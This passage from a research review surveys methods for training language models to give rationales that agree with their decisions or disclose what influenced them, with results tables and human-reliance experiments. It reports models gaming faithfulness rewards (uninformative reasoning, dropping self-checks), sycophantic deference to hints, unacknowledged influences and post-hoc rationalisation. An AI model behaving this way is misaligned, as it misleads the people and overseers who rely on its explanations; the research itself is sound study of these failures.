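An explanation can also score well because it states the verdict. In both before-and-after examples that Zhao and Daumé give, the explanation written after DPO opens by restating the verdict, as in "The review is truthful for the following reasons", while the one written before DPO doesn't. That sentence would probably make the model more confident in "truthful" whatever reasons followed. Two examples are too few to show how common this was, but the researchers could check by deleting such sentences before scoring.

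In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain the answers to exam questions in biology, medicine and law. A separate model scored each explanation by how strongly it implied the correct answer. Training on this score alone produced short snippets that repeated the answer. The researchers then combined the score with another model's rating of the explanation's quality. This combined reward raised the implication score in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject, but it still measured support for the correct answer rather than for the answer the model itself had chosen.

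Another approach checks only whether the reasons favour the decision. *OS-Oracle* (2025) trains models to judge whether an action on a computer screen, such as a click, is correct. During GRPO, the model sometimes gave reasons that supported an action and then judged it wrong. The researchers added a reward of 1 when the reasons and the judgement agreed and 0 when they didn't, alongside rewards for accuracy and format. Because the rewards are added together, a wrong judgement with matching reasons still earns the reward for agreement.

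*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a model answering questions about images earned credit only if its answer was correct and its reasoning supported it. This helped to keep the reasoning and answers in agreement. But some training prompts included a correct caption or correct reasoning, and the model learned to follow these rather than to tell valid reasoning from invalid. The reward could not discourage this, because the copied reasoning and answer still agreed.

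### Imitating rationales that fit the answer

A developer can also improve agreement by choosing training examples in which the rationale always fits the answer. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four small models judge whether an image would persuade people of a message such as "Make coffee at home". They compared the models without further training, after GRPO training that rewarded correct answers, and after training to imitate rationales from larger models that had seen the correct answer. All three versions gave the rationale before the decision.

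Lee and colleagues define agreement as whether a reader could derive the decision from the rationale. GPT-5 made this judgement and matched the majority view of human annotators 99.6% of the time. The researchers also measured sensitivity, a kind of counterfactual test. GPT-5 wrote instructions for weakening the visual evidence that a rationale cited, another model edited the image accordingly, and the researchers checked whether confidence in the original decision fell. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four models:

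| | Untrained | Rewarded for answers | Trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 56.5 | 65.8 | 74.5 |
| Agreement | 90.3 | 91.8 | 99.1 |
| Rationale fits the image | 61.5 | 67.6 | 79.3 |
| Sensitivity to cited evidence | 75.1 | 59.2 | 65.7 |

Rewarding correct answers barely improved agreement between rationale and decision, because a response could contradict itself and still earn the reward. For example, a model trained this way argued that an image effectively conveyed the message "Do not place flammable items near the gas stove", then decided that the image was unpersuasive. The decision was correct, so it would have earned the full reward. Of the 21 responses in that setting whose rationale and decision disagreed, 17 had the correct decision.

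Training on rationales raised agreement between rationale and decision by 9 points, almost eliminating mismatches, but did not make decisions more sensitive to the evidence cited. Edits to that evidence lowered confidence in 75.1% of cases for the untrained models and 65.7% for those trained on rationales. Edits that should have made no difference also lowered confidence, in about 54% and 47% of cases. Subtracting these rates leaves 21 and 19 points, so dependence on the cited evidence stayed about the same or fell slightly.

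Better agreement did not help identify mistakes either. After training on rationales, the Qwen model gave a rationale that fitted both the image and the decision for 82% of its correct decisions and 81% of its incorrect ones.

### Two definitions of agreement in clinical triage

*Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) uses nurses' notes from a telephone health line in Alberta, Canada. The model reads a note, chooses one of 12 recommendations, from home care to calling an ambulance, and then explains its choice. In one case, an infant had repeatedly gasped for air. A model trained with an earlier method wrote that this required "immediate evaluation" but recommended seeing a physician within 24 hours.

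Reason2Decide attributes mismatches between a model's rationales and its recommendations to a difference between training and use: in training, models practise explaining correct recommendations, but in use they have to explain their own, which may be wrong. The paper's method first teaches the model to write rationales, then trains it to choose recommendations and explain them together. This second stage gradually replaces the correct recommendation in the prompt with the model's own choice, up to 90% of the time.

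Reason2Decide defines agreement as a score from 1 to 5 that the language model Qwen3-8B gives for how well the rationale justifies the recommendation. The 250-million-parameter version averaged 4.37, compared with 4.05 for the earlier method, and its F1 on the recommendations was about five points higher.

The paper on this method's successor points out a flaw in it. When the model is trained to explain its own wrong choice, it still has to imitate the rationale for the correct one. If it chose home care for the gasping infant, training would push it to explain that choice by saying the infant needed urgent attention.

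Hasan, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Reason2Decide-C*, made two changes. The new system, R2D-C, mostly practises explaining its own choices when it is confident in them. It also feeds each rationale back into the model without the nurse's note and trains the model to recover the recommendation in the prompt. Agreement now means that the model makes the same recommendation from the rationale alone as from the note. The table gives percentages for the two model sizes:

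| | Small: original | Small: R2D-C | Larger: original | Larger: R2D-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 39.6 | 81.3 | 45.3 | 86.3 |
| Correct choice recovered from reference rationale | 41.5 | 77.9 | 46.6 | 82.9 |
| F1 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 59.9 | 60.3 |

The larger original model averaged 4.37 out of 5 under the first definition but was consistent less than half the time under the second. This may be because the original model was never trained to decide from a rationale alone. As the middle row shows, it usually failed to recover the right recommendation even from the reference rationales, the training targets that Qwen3-8B had written to justify that recommendation. So some of the gain in agreement probably comes from R2D-C reading rationales better rather than writing better ones. On a separate diagnosis task, the original model had near-perfect F1 but almost zero agreement, and it also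 scored almost zero on the reference rationales.

Qwen3-8B, used as an outside evaluator, also rated R2D-C's rationales higher than the original model's, so the writing did improve, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that R2D-C's rationales reveal its internal reasoning. The model writes each rationale after making its choice, with the choice in the prompt, so agreement shows that the choice can be recovered from the rationale. This measure of agreement is close to what Dasgupta and colleagues call "consistency", which they show equals the accuracy with which a simple decoder can guess decisions from explanations.

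### Information inside the model that never reaches the text

Agreement can also exist inside the network while the text itself makes no sense as an explanation. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models to process a problem, a rationale and then a short claim that a computer program could check. They added a *consistency head*, a simple classifier that averages the network's internal activity over the words of the rationale and predicts the program's verdict from it. The training minimises

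language error + λ₁ × claim error + λ₂ × consistency-head error

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each extra term. If the head predicts well, the network's activity during the rationale contains information about the correct claim.

In an artificial task with eight possible claims, models given ordinary training always chose the right claim. However, a classifier could recover that claim from the rationale only about 9% of the time, no better than guessing. Training with the head raised this to 100%. The researchers then replaced the network's activity over the rationale with activity from another example. The claim changed to match the other example in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% after ordinary training. In this task, training with the head made claims depend more on how the network represented the rationale.

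The theorem-proving setting used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took a theorem, a proposed proof and a rationale as input, and output a claim about whether Lean would accept the proof. The head's accuracy was 100%, compared with 51% without the consistency term. The researchers also paired valid proofs with rationales for rejecting them, and invalid proofs with rationales for accepting them. A head trained on the rationale always gave the verdict that the rationale supported. But the same model's own claims were correct only 64% of the time, so they often didn't reflect information that the head could extract perfectly. The rationales came from small sets of stock phrases for good and bad proofs, which made the head's task easy.

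In the Go setting, the program KataGo estimated each player's chance of winning, and the head had to predict from a written commentary which of ten ranges this estimate fell in. The head chose the correct range 81% of the time with the consistency term and 25% without it. This task was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers generated the commentary from templates that already used KataGo's estimate.

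In the code setting, the model had to explain a piece of code and make 12 claims about it, such as how its running time grows with the size of the input. The heads recovered the correct claims 98.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% without the consistency term. Yet the explanations described other programs. For a program that sorts a list, the model's claims were correct, including that the running time grows with the square of the list's length. But the model wrote in its explanation that the code "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", with a running time proportional to the length. It explained a program for encrypting text as a search for palindromes, and a test for prime numbers as a method of searching a sorted list. The explanations gave the right growth rate in about 18% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

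Ananthula and Kumarappan tested two alternative explanations for this failure. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 instead of an untrained one did not help, and neither did raising the weight on the consistency term from 1 to 10,000. The head was already perfect after one pass through the data, so the consistency term had almost no error left to correct, and the term was never applied to the words the model wrote.

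The failure is less surprising because the researchers had deliberately paired code with mismatched explanations in the training data, and the model learned to reproduce that pattern. The result still shows that a near-perfect internal score can accompany useless explanations, and that increasing the score's weight won't fix them. The sorting explanation plainly contradicts the claims beside it, so a reward for agreement in the text itself could have caught a mismatch that the head did not detect. Ananthula and Kumarappan similarly recommend using reinforcement learning to reward the text that the model produces.

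### Changing the reasons or changing the decision

A model can resolve a mismatch between its rationale and its decision by changing either one. In the case of the gasping infant, it could change its recommendation to fit its reasons and send the infant to hospital, or it could keep the 24-hour recommendation and write that the infant seemed comfortable. Both responses would receive the full reward for agreement, but the second would be worse than the original mismatch, which at least gave the nurse a reason to check the recommendation.

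Which of these happens depends on the order of writing and on the rest of the reward. Zhao and Daumé fix the verdict before training the explanation, so only the explanation can change. When the rationale comes first, as in the persuasion study, the decision can change too, but not always for the better. The model that gave the correct answer about the gas-stove image had written an argument for the wrong one, so it would have been wrong if its answer had matched its argument. Also rewarding correct decisions reduces both risks, at least where the developer knows the correct decision.

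Agreement rewards reduce one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the rationale supports a different decision from the one the model made. Among the persuasion models, such rationales fell from about 10% of responses to 1%. But as Parcalabescu and Frank warned, a model can still produce its decision and its rationale through separate processes whose results happen to match.

If the invoice model flags a supplier because of its country, Zhao and Daumé's measure might even give a higher score to a rationale that cites the amount. The model's 80% confidence already reflects the country, so reading "the supplier's country" may add nothing and score 0. A new argument about the amount that raised the model's confidence to 90% would score +0.81. Training on this score would teach the model to find the most convincing argument for a decision it had already made.

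## Training that rewards passing tests of faithfulness

Counterfactual tests supply some of the information about causes that a reward for agreement lacks, so a developer can reward a model for giving rationales that pass them. The correct rationale then depends on which model is writing it. Suppose that changing the country flips one invoice model's decision but not another's. The sentence "I flagged this because of the country" is then true only when the first model writes it. Nobody can therefore write the correct explanations in advance, as Camburu and colleagues' crowd workers did when they explained labels, and the developer has to find them by testing the model. These explanations can go out of date as training changes the model.

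### Building explanations to imitate

One way to use such tests is to build explanations that are likely to pass them and train the model to imitate those explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2. They blanked out one word of an input at a time, much as Zhang and colleagues did for their word rankings, to find the word that the model's confidence depended on most. They treated that word, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early", as the correct explanation.

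Explanations came in three styles. The model could name the word behind its decision ("hate"), repeat the sentence with that word blanked out, or replace the word with one that should reverse the decision ("I love waking up early"). An explanation passed the test if making the edit it implied changed the model's decision. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, identifying how two sentences relate, and sorting news headlines by topic. Each training run used 50,000 explanations, plus 10,000 general examples to preserve the model's other skills.

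On the tweets, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming the word, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking it out, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing it. Across both models and all tasks and styles, the rate rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training on correct labels without explanations usually either barely raised the rate or lowered it, so extra practice at the task does not account for the improvement.

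The pass rates are low partly because removing one word often leaves enough evidence for the same decision. Even the explanations that the researchers built for naming words in tweets passed only 30% to 34% of the time. The pass rate would rise if training simply made the models' decisions easier to flip. Measuring how often deleting random words flips decisions before and after training would show how much of the gain came from this.

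The gains carried over best to new tasks when the model only had to name words. Training on tweets raised the larger model's pass rate for naming words by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on headlines, while gains in the other two styles mostly did not carry over. When the researchers lifted the one-word limit, the pass rate for naming words in tweets was 43.5% after training, up from 23.4% before. Longer lists are more likely to pass because deleting more words changes more decisions. But naming words was also the only style in which training helped consistently when Doi and colleagues compared explanations of equal length.

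Training in one style also improved the others. For example, a model that had only practised naming words in tweets got better at blanking them out and replacing them. All three styles depend on finding the same word, which makes this improvement less surprising. The words the model chose also suggest a simpler skill than self-knowledge. In explanations that passed the test, it often named "hate" and "love" for tweets, and "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for headlines. Doi and colleagues take the change of vocabulary as a sign that the model had not learned a fixed list. But these words, like the edits in Kalyvas and colleagues' study, would probably sway most classifiers.

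The method is hard to extend to chains of thought because each step would have to influence both the later steps and the answer, as Doi and colleagues point out.

### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

Reinforcement learning removes the need to write the explanations in advance. Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to write free-form explanations as follows:

1. Insert a factor into a question. This is either a single word, such as "secretly", or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". For single words, a language model picks the most natural-sounding of several candidates.
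2. Record the model's decision with and without the factor, and note whether it changed.
3. Balance the data, so that half the insertions changed the decision and half didn't. Otherwise, a model could earn most of the reward by never mentioning anything.
4. Have the model write 16 explanations of its decision on the altered question. Each earns 1 if it mentions a factor that changed the decision or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes the better explanations more likely.

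The table shows Phi-CCT, the correlation between a factor's influence on the model's decision and its mention in the explanation, before and after training. "Familiar" means unseen questions from the two datasets used in training, and "new" means questions from two other datasets.

| Inserted factor | Llama, familiar | Llama, new | Qwen, familiar | Qwen, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
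| Opinion | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large. On new datasets, the gains for single words almost disappear, although the paper describes generalisation across datasets as consistent. For opinions, Qwen's gain carried over fully to new datasets and Llama's only partly.

Opinions may be easier because the model can work out the right response without any information about its own processing. In these data, the opinion always favours a wrong answer, so if the model gives that answer, the opinion probably changed its decision. The model can therefore follow a simple rule and mention the opinion whenever its answer matches it. No similar rule exists for a word like "secretly". One of Qwen's explanations after training fits the rule for opinions. A colleague had said the answer was C, the model switched to C, and its explanation ended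 by stating that the colleague's answer was correct. That counts as a mention, although it doesn't tell the reader that the colleague's opinion changed the model's answer.

Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which the models learned to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a factor had changed their decision. They conclude that the models learned to detect a factor's influence but not to disclose it. When asked to explain their decisions, the trained models often wrote that the inserted word had made no difference. This may be because answering yes or no gives a model no practice at writing explanations.

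Some of the reported scores for supervised training may be wrong. For opinions, the paper's text gives 0.664 and 0.607, the same scores that its tables give for reinforcement learning. The Llama rows in the supervised table also seem to be misplaced, since the model trained on opinions scores 0.67 on single words and only 0.27 on opinions. In Qwen's rows, which are more plausible, the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for single words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. On new datasets the correlation was only 0.12 and 0.13, so even detection generalized poorly.

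Training on one kind of factor barely helped with the other. The exception on familiar datasets was Llama, whose score on single words rose from 0.05 to 0.18 after training on opinions. The paper's text reports this result backwards, as a gain on opinions from training on single words, and suggests that the model had learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. According to the table, training on single words raised Llama's score on opinions only from 0.04 to 0.06, which is within the margin of error.

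The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no factor. Cheah and colleagues interpret this as caution, because a shorter text is less likely to mention a factor by mistake. They found no sign that the models were copying the question to make sure they mentioned a factor, but they warn that short explanations may leave out context that a person needs to check the decision.

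Cheah and colleagues' most important warning is that they computed the labels only once, from the model before training. Suppose that "secretly" flipped a decision before training but no longer does. Training still rewards the model for mentioning it, so the model learns to report an influence that no longer exists. The scores could also rise without better disclosure if the model's decisions drift towards the old labels. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original ones. If they use the original ones, the trained model is partly explaining decisions that a different model made. The obvious remedy is to retest the model at every step, which they leave for future work.

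### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other decisions

A search for an inserted word can't tell whether an explanation conveys the word's effect. Hase and Potts use a reader instead, in a method they call counterfactual simulation training:

1. Create pairs of questions. In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the second question is the same without it. In the other version, a language model writes a related question on the same topic.
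2. Run the model on both questions.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer for the original question, and have it predict the answer to the other one. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. A simulator that sees the answer without the reasoning provides a baseline.
4. Have an untrained copy of the model rewrite unfaithful reasoning so that it states the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly.
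5. Train the model to make the faithful texts more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely, then repeat from step 2.

The training minimises

−R × log p(faithful text) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(unfaithful text))

where p is the probability that the model gives to a text and its answer. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one or the reverse.

In one question, a woman asked whether it was morally unacceptable that she had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast. The prompt added that the user thought it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it called the act inconsiderate, wrote that it would normally answer yes, and then said "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". A reader can tell from the second explanation what the model would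 have answered without the user's opinion.

Training raised the geometric mean of the simulator's detection rates by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On sentence pairs, the simulator caught 87% of influential cues, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The 35-point gain in the paper's abstract comes from general-knowledge exam questions. The abstract describes it as a gain in accuracy, but the results section reports the geometric mean. A smaller model trained on the exam questions also improved by 28 to 47 points on three datasets it was not trained on.

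On related questions without cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. In one example where training helped, the model had to answer whether a man with a backpack looking at objects on the ground must be hiking. Before training, it answered no because he might be on a street. The simulator then predicted a yes when the related question put him on a mountain trail, but the model still answered no. After training, the model's reason was that he might just be standing there, and the simulator predicted its answer to the related question correctly. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the answers improved as well, so the improvement there came from the answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning.

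Hase and Potts offer an explanation for the difference between 35 points and 2. When they moved the cue into the second question, the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it couldn't see, so it had to guess which cue to discuss. Related questions pose the same problem because they can change almost anything about the original. An invoice model that sees a line giving an accountant's opinion can address that line in its explanation, but it can't predict which of the many possible changes to an invoice it will need to address.

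### Prompts, imitation and evidence against an answer

Instructions alone help much less than training. Hase and Potts tried telling Qwen3-235B to reason exhaustively, giving it Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, and describing the test to it. Describing the test worked best and raised the geometric mean by 11 points, while their training raised it by 36. Increasing the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b made almost no difference.

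The developers of counterfactual simulation training also compared it with *verbalization finetuning*, which Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025. Verbalization finetuning finds reasoning in which a monitor missed a cue's influence, has a language model rewrite it to admit the influence, and trains the model to imitate the rewritten reasoning. It raised the geometric mean by 5 points, compared with 27 for counterfactual simulation training, which produced more detections and fewer false alarms. Counterfactual simulation training penalises unfaithful text, which may explain some of the difference. However, its developers ran the comparison themselves, using one model and one set of questions.

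Rewriting the reasoning was also much faster than leaving the model to find faithful reasoning by trial and error. With rewriting, gpt-oss-120b reached a geometric mean of 78% in two hours, compared with more than ten for reinforcement learning alone. Its reasoning stayed at about 135 words with rewriting but grew from 137 words to 187 with reinforcement learning alone. Cheah and colleagues' reward made explanations shorter, probably because it penalised irrelevant mentions, whereas a simulator can ignore them.

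The training largely failed on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. For these, Qwen3-235B's geometric mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer. Every question had two options, so evidence against one was in effect evidence for the other, yet the model's habit of disclosing cues for an answer did not transfer to cues against one. The two kinds of cue changed 18% and 22% of answers, so too little influence can't explain the failure. Faulty training examples can't explain it either, because the model learned those perfectly and failed only on new questions. Hase and Potts suspect that the model handles negation badly.

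### Admitting an influence without resisting it

In the doughnut case, the model answers no both before and after training, as Hase and Potts intend. Their method does not specify which evidence a model should use, so a trained model can defer to professors as often as before, provided that it says so. Similarly, in the toy example, using a cue was penalized only when the model did not mention it.

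The reward can make decisions less steady. Reasoning usually receives the weight of 5 when a cue has changed the answer, because the simulator rarely predicts the change without the reasoning. The weight therefore rewards the model both for disclosing a cue's influence and for being influenced. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the cues' influence roughly constant in large models. They report that a higher weight can increase the influence, and that a lower one can reduce it while making the simulator more accurate. A developer who wanted steadier decisions as well as honest reasoning could start by lowering the weight.

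The training may also change how the model decides. Because the reasoning comes before the answer, the model may have learned to work out its own view first and then defer to the user. Its account would be accurate because the model now follows the procedure it describes. That would help someone monitoring the trained model, but it would reveal little about how the model reached the same answer before this training.

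### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

The rewards described so far target explanatory faithfulness. Others target causal faithfulness by scoring a model higher when its answer depends on its written reasoning. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the truncation and inserted-mistake tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* as rewards for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and found that the model learned to exploit them.

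A model can raise its reward under the truncation test by writing reasoning that contains little information. The answer is then closer to a guess and so is likely to change wherever the researcher cuts the text. On a set of logic and number puzzles, the reasoning averaged 350 tokens (pieces of words) under one such reward and 316 under another, compared with 1,890 when the reward covered only correct answers and the output format. Under those two rewards, only 27% and 30% of the texts derived the answer they gave.

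Under the test with inserted mistakes, a model loses reward if it notices the mistake and recovers, so it gets more reward if it stops checking its work. The share of texts with phrases like "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% under the ordinary reward to 12% under this one. In a number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. A developer who used this reward to train a model to process invoices would be training it not to catch arithmetic errors.

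Yu and colleagues propose shuffling the steps, which leaves the content of each step intact. Their score is

log-probability of the answer after the original reasoning − average log-probability after shuffled reasoning

If the answer has a log-probability of −0.1 after the original text, and −0.5 and −0.9 after two shuffled versions, the score is −0.1 minus the average of the shuffled values, −0.7, which gives 0.6. Only correct answers can receive this bonus, and its size depends on their rank within the group. With four correct answers, the bonuses are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the bonus never makes a wrong answer worthwhile.

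The method raised accuracy on five unfamiliar types of puzzle to 46.8%, from 41.8% with the ordinary reward. The researchers also gave the models hints that pointed to wrong answers. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer, along with a score for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with such hints:

| Reward | Acknowledged the hint (%) | Sycophancy (%) |
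|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.2 | 10.6 |
| Correct answers | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| Plus truncation, change of answer | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| Plus truncation, change of probability | 10.7 | 19.1 |
| Plus inserted mistakes | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| Plus shuffled steps | 34.0 | 21.8 |

Training the model to pass any of the three older tests made it less likely to acknowledge hints, even though researchers had designed two of the tests to measure faithfulness. In one case, a hint gave a slightly wrong probability for getting two heads in six coin tosses. The model trained with inserted mistakes wrote the right multiplication and then gave the hint's number as the result. The model trained with shuffled steps calculated the right number, noted that the prompt's metadata suggested another, and gave that one as its answer.

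That model still gave the wrong answer, however, and training with shuffled steps produced the most sycophantic model. If the sycophancy score is the share of questions on which a hint changed the answer, multiplying its average by the average share of those hints that went unacknowledged gives a rough rate of hidden influence. Before training, the model followed a hint without acknowledging it on about 8% of questions (10.6% × 0.80). After training with shuffled steps, it did so on about 14% (21.8% × 0.66). The trained model acknowledged a larger share of the hints that changed its answer, but hints changed its answer about twice as often. It also became less willing to decline unanswerable questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model which relies more on its reasoning is more easily influenced by whatever enters that reasoning.

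The shuffling score is also an imperfect measure of dependence. The original model computes it, so it reflects how much the order of the steps affects that model, which may differ from the model being trained. Order also matters much more in a calculation than in a list of reasons. If the invoice model flagged a supplier for three independent reasons, shuffling them would change little, so the rationale would score near zero even if the decision depended on all three.

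### When training runs differ more than rewards

The model in *Why2Speak* follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

1 × (1 + 0.3 × dependence) for a correct decision, and 0 for a wrong one

where dependence is 1 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision and 0 otherwise. The reward brought no measurable improvement in decisions or faithfulness over the untrained model.

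A control experiment on the untrained model suggests why. Cutting the reasoning halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. So much of the apparent dependence was on having an intact stretch of reasoning, regardless of its content. Without any reasoning, the model spoke at nearly every opportunity. The 12.6-percentage-point difference better measures how much the content mattered, because the cut version kept half of the real reasoning and the filler kept none.

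GRPO may also have provided little training signal. When all eight sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward, each reward equals the group average and the model learns nothing from them. This happened in about 15 of every 16 groups, including those in which the model was confidently wrong. More varied sampling cut the share to about 3 in 16, but the decisions did not improve.

The researchers trained the model three times with each reward, changing only the random seed. The table shows the measure of content dependence for each run, in percentage points:

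| Run | Correct decisions only | Plus dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 2 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

Comparing only the second run of each would have suggested that the dependence reward helped by 18 points, while comparing only the third would have suggested that it hurt by almost 5. The averages are 2.9 and 8.4, and the difference between them is about as large as its standard error. None of the six runs reached the untrained model's 12.6. Testing more conversations would not have solved the problem, because each run's result was statistically significant on its own.

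This affects how far we can trust the other experiments. Hase and Potts averaged their main results over five seeds, and gains of 31 to 48 points are far too large to come from chance variation between training runs. Cheah and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling the test questions, so the margins don't include that variation. Llama's rise from 0.05 to 0.54 on single words would probably recur if the training were repeated, but its rise to 0.18 after training on opinions might not.

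## Experiments with people who rely on the explanations

People often read a model's explanation and then make the final decision themselves, such as whether to pay an invoice or how to treat a patient. To study the effect of explanations on these decisions, researchers show people a model's recommendation with or without an explanation and compare the results. The experiments below show how fluent explanations affect readers in general. None compares a model before and after training for coherent rationales, so the effect of that training has to be inferred.

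### Four outcomes, and why ratings can't replace them

The most obvious outcome to measure is the accuracy of the final decision. A second is how often people accept wrong advice, which Sun and others call "overreliance". *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines a third, *error recovery*, as the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person rejects the advice and finds the right answer. A fourth is whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

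Accuracy depends on how people respond to good and bad advice:

accuracy = share of advice that is right × agreement with right advice + share that is wrong × error recovery

Suppose the invoice model is right about 90% of invoices. Without rationales, analysts accept 90% of its correct verdicts and overrule 40% of its wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 85%. With rationales, they accept 95% of the correct verdicts and overrule 20% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5%. The rationales improve accuracy, but the analysts catch half as many of the model's mistakes, and catching mistakes may be why the company employs them.

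People's ratings of how much they trust a system or how clear they find it are a poor substitute for these outcomes, though they are easier to collect. In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, three groups saw different kinds of information alongside the same AI answers. Their average trust ratings did not differ significantly (4.45, 4.00 and 3.80 on a scale from 1 to 5), but their accuracy was 72.5%, 47.0% and 55.5%, respectively.

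People may also prefer explanations that are harder to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave participants reasoning in six formats and asked them to detect and locate errors. Participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but simple chains of thought were better for verifying answers. With the preferred formats, participants more often reported errors in correct reasoning, and they reported high trust but were less willing to check. A reward model trained on these participants' choices could therefore favour rationales that are less useful for verifying answers.

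### A recommendation with and without reasons

MIT Solve runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that it received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports a field experiment on this kind of screening, in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 submissions. They worked without AI, with an AI recommendation to pass or reject each submission, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes 72 of the evaluators as experts and 156 as community screeners.

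Evaluators who saw rationales relied more on the AI. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper, which concludes that recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions but adding narratives did not. The narratives made evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down more submissions that a separate panel of experts thought should advance.

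The researchers' account of why this happened has changed. An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), used mouse movements to measure how closely evaluators engaged with the AI's advice. When the AI marked a submission as failing an objective criterion, deeper engagement was associated with more overrides, especially among people who saw narratives. The researchers interpreted this as greater scrutiny. In the version that Wright quotes, they say that narratives suppress "productive overrides" (correct rejections of bad advice) because persuasive text replaces checking.

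The two findings can both be true. The mouse data compare people who chose to look closely with those who did not, and the first group may already have had doubts. The finding about reliance comes from comparing the experimental conditions, so it is better evidence of the narratives' effect. However, a "wrong" rejection means one the panel disagreed with. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the panel had four members, and other experts might have made different choices about such new projects.

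MIT Solve is more positive about its tool, saying that it halved screening time and helped novices most. But MIT Solve also warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unusual ideas with high potential.

### Making the explanation more persuasive

If explanations increase reliance, more persuasive ones might increase it further. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this on 320 people recruited online. Half of them guessed whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half guessed whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw no explanation. The others saw one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

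Explanations did not significantly change accuracy or the match between confidence and correctness. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for the persuasive style was not quite significant. The extreme style had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put readers off. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations.

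The accuracy result does not rule out a small benefit. If the AI is right 70% of the time and explanations make people follow both its right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. The experiment would probably miss a 2-point gain, because each style had 80 readers who made 20 decisions each, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference between two styles even if every decision is independent.

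In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so explanations seem to have made people worse at telling the two apart. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction outperformed the AI, compared with 31% of those who saw neutral explanations and 23% to 24% of those who saw either of the two persuasive styles, but these differences were not significant.

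Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the effect of training a model to write convincing text, but the researchers changed the style with a prompt, not by training. A reward based on readers' judgements would favour whatever style readers found convincing, which might be the neutral style rather than the overblown prose of the extreme condition.

### Arguments for and against the same answer

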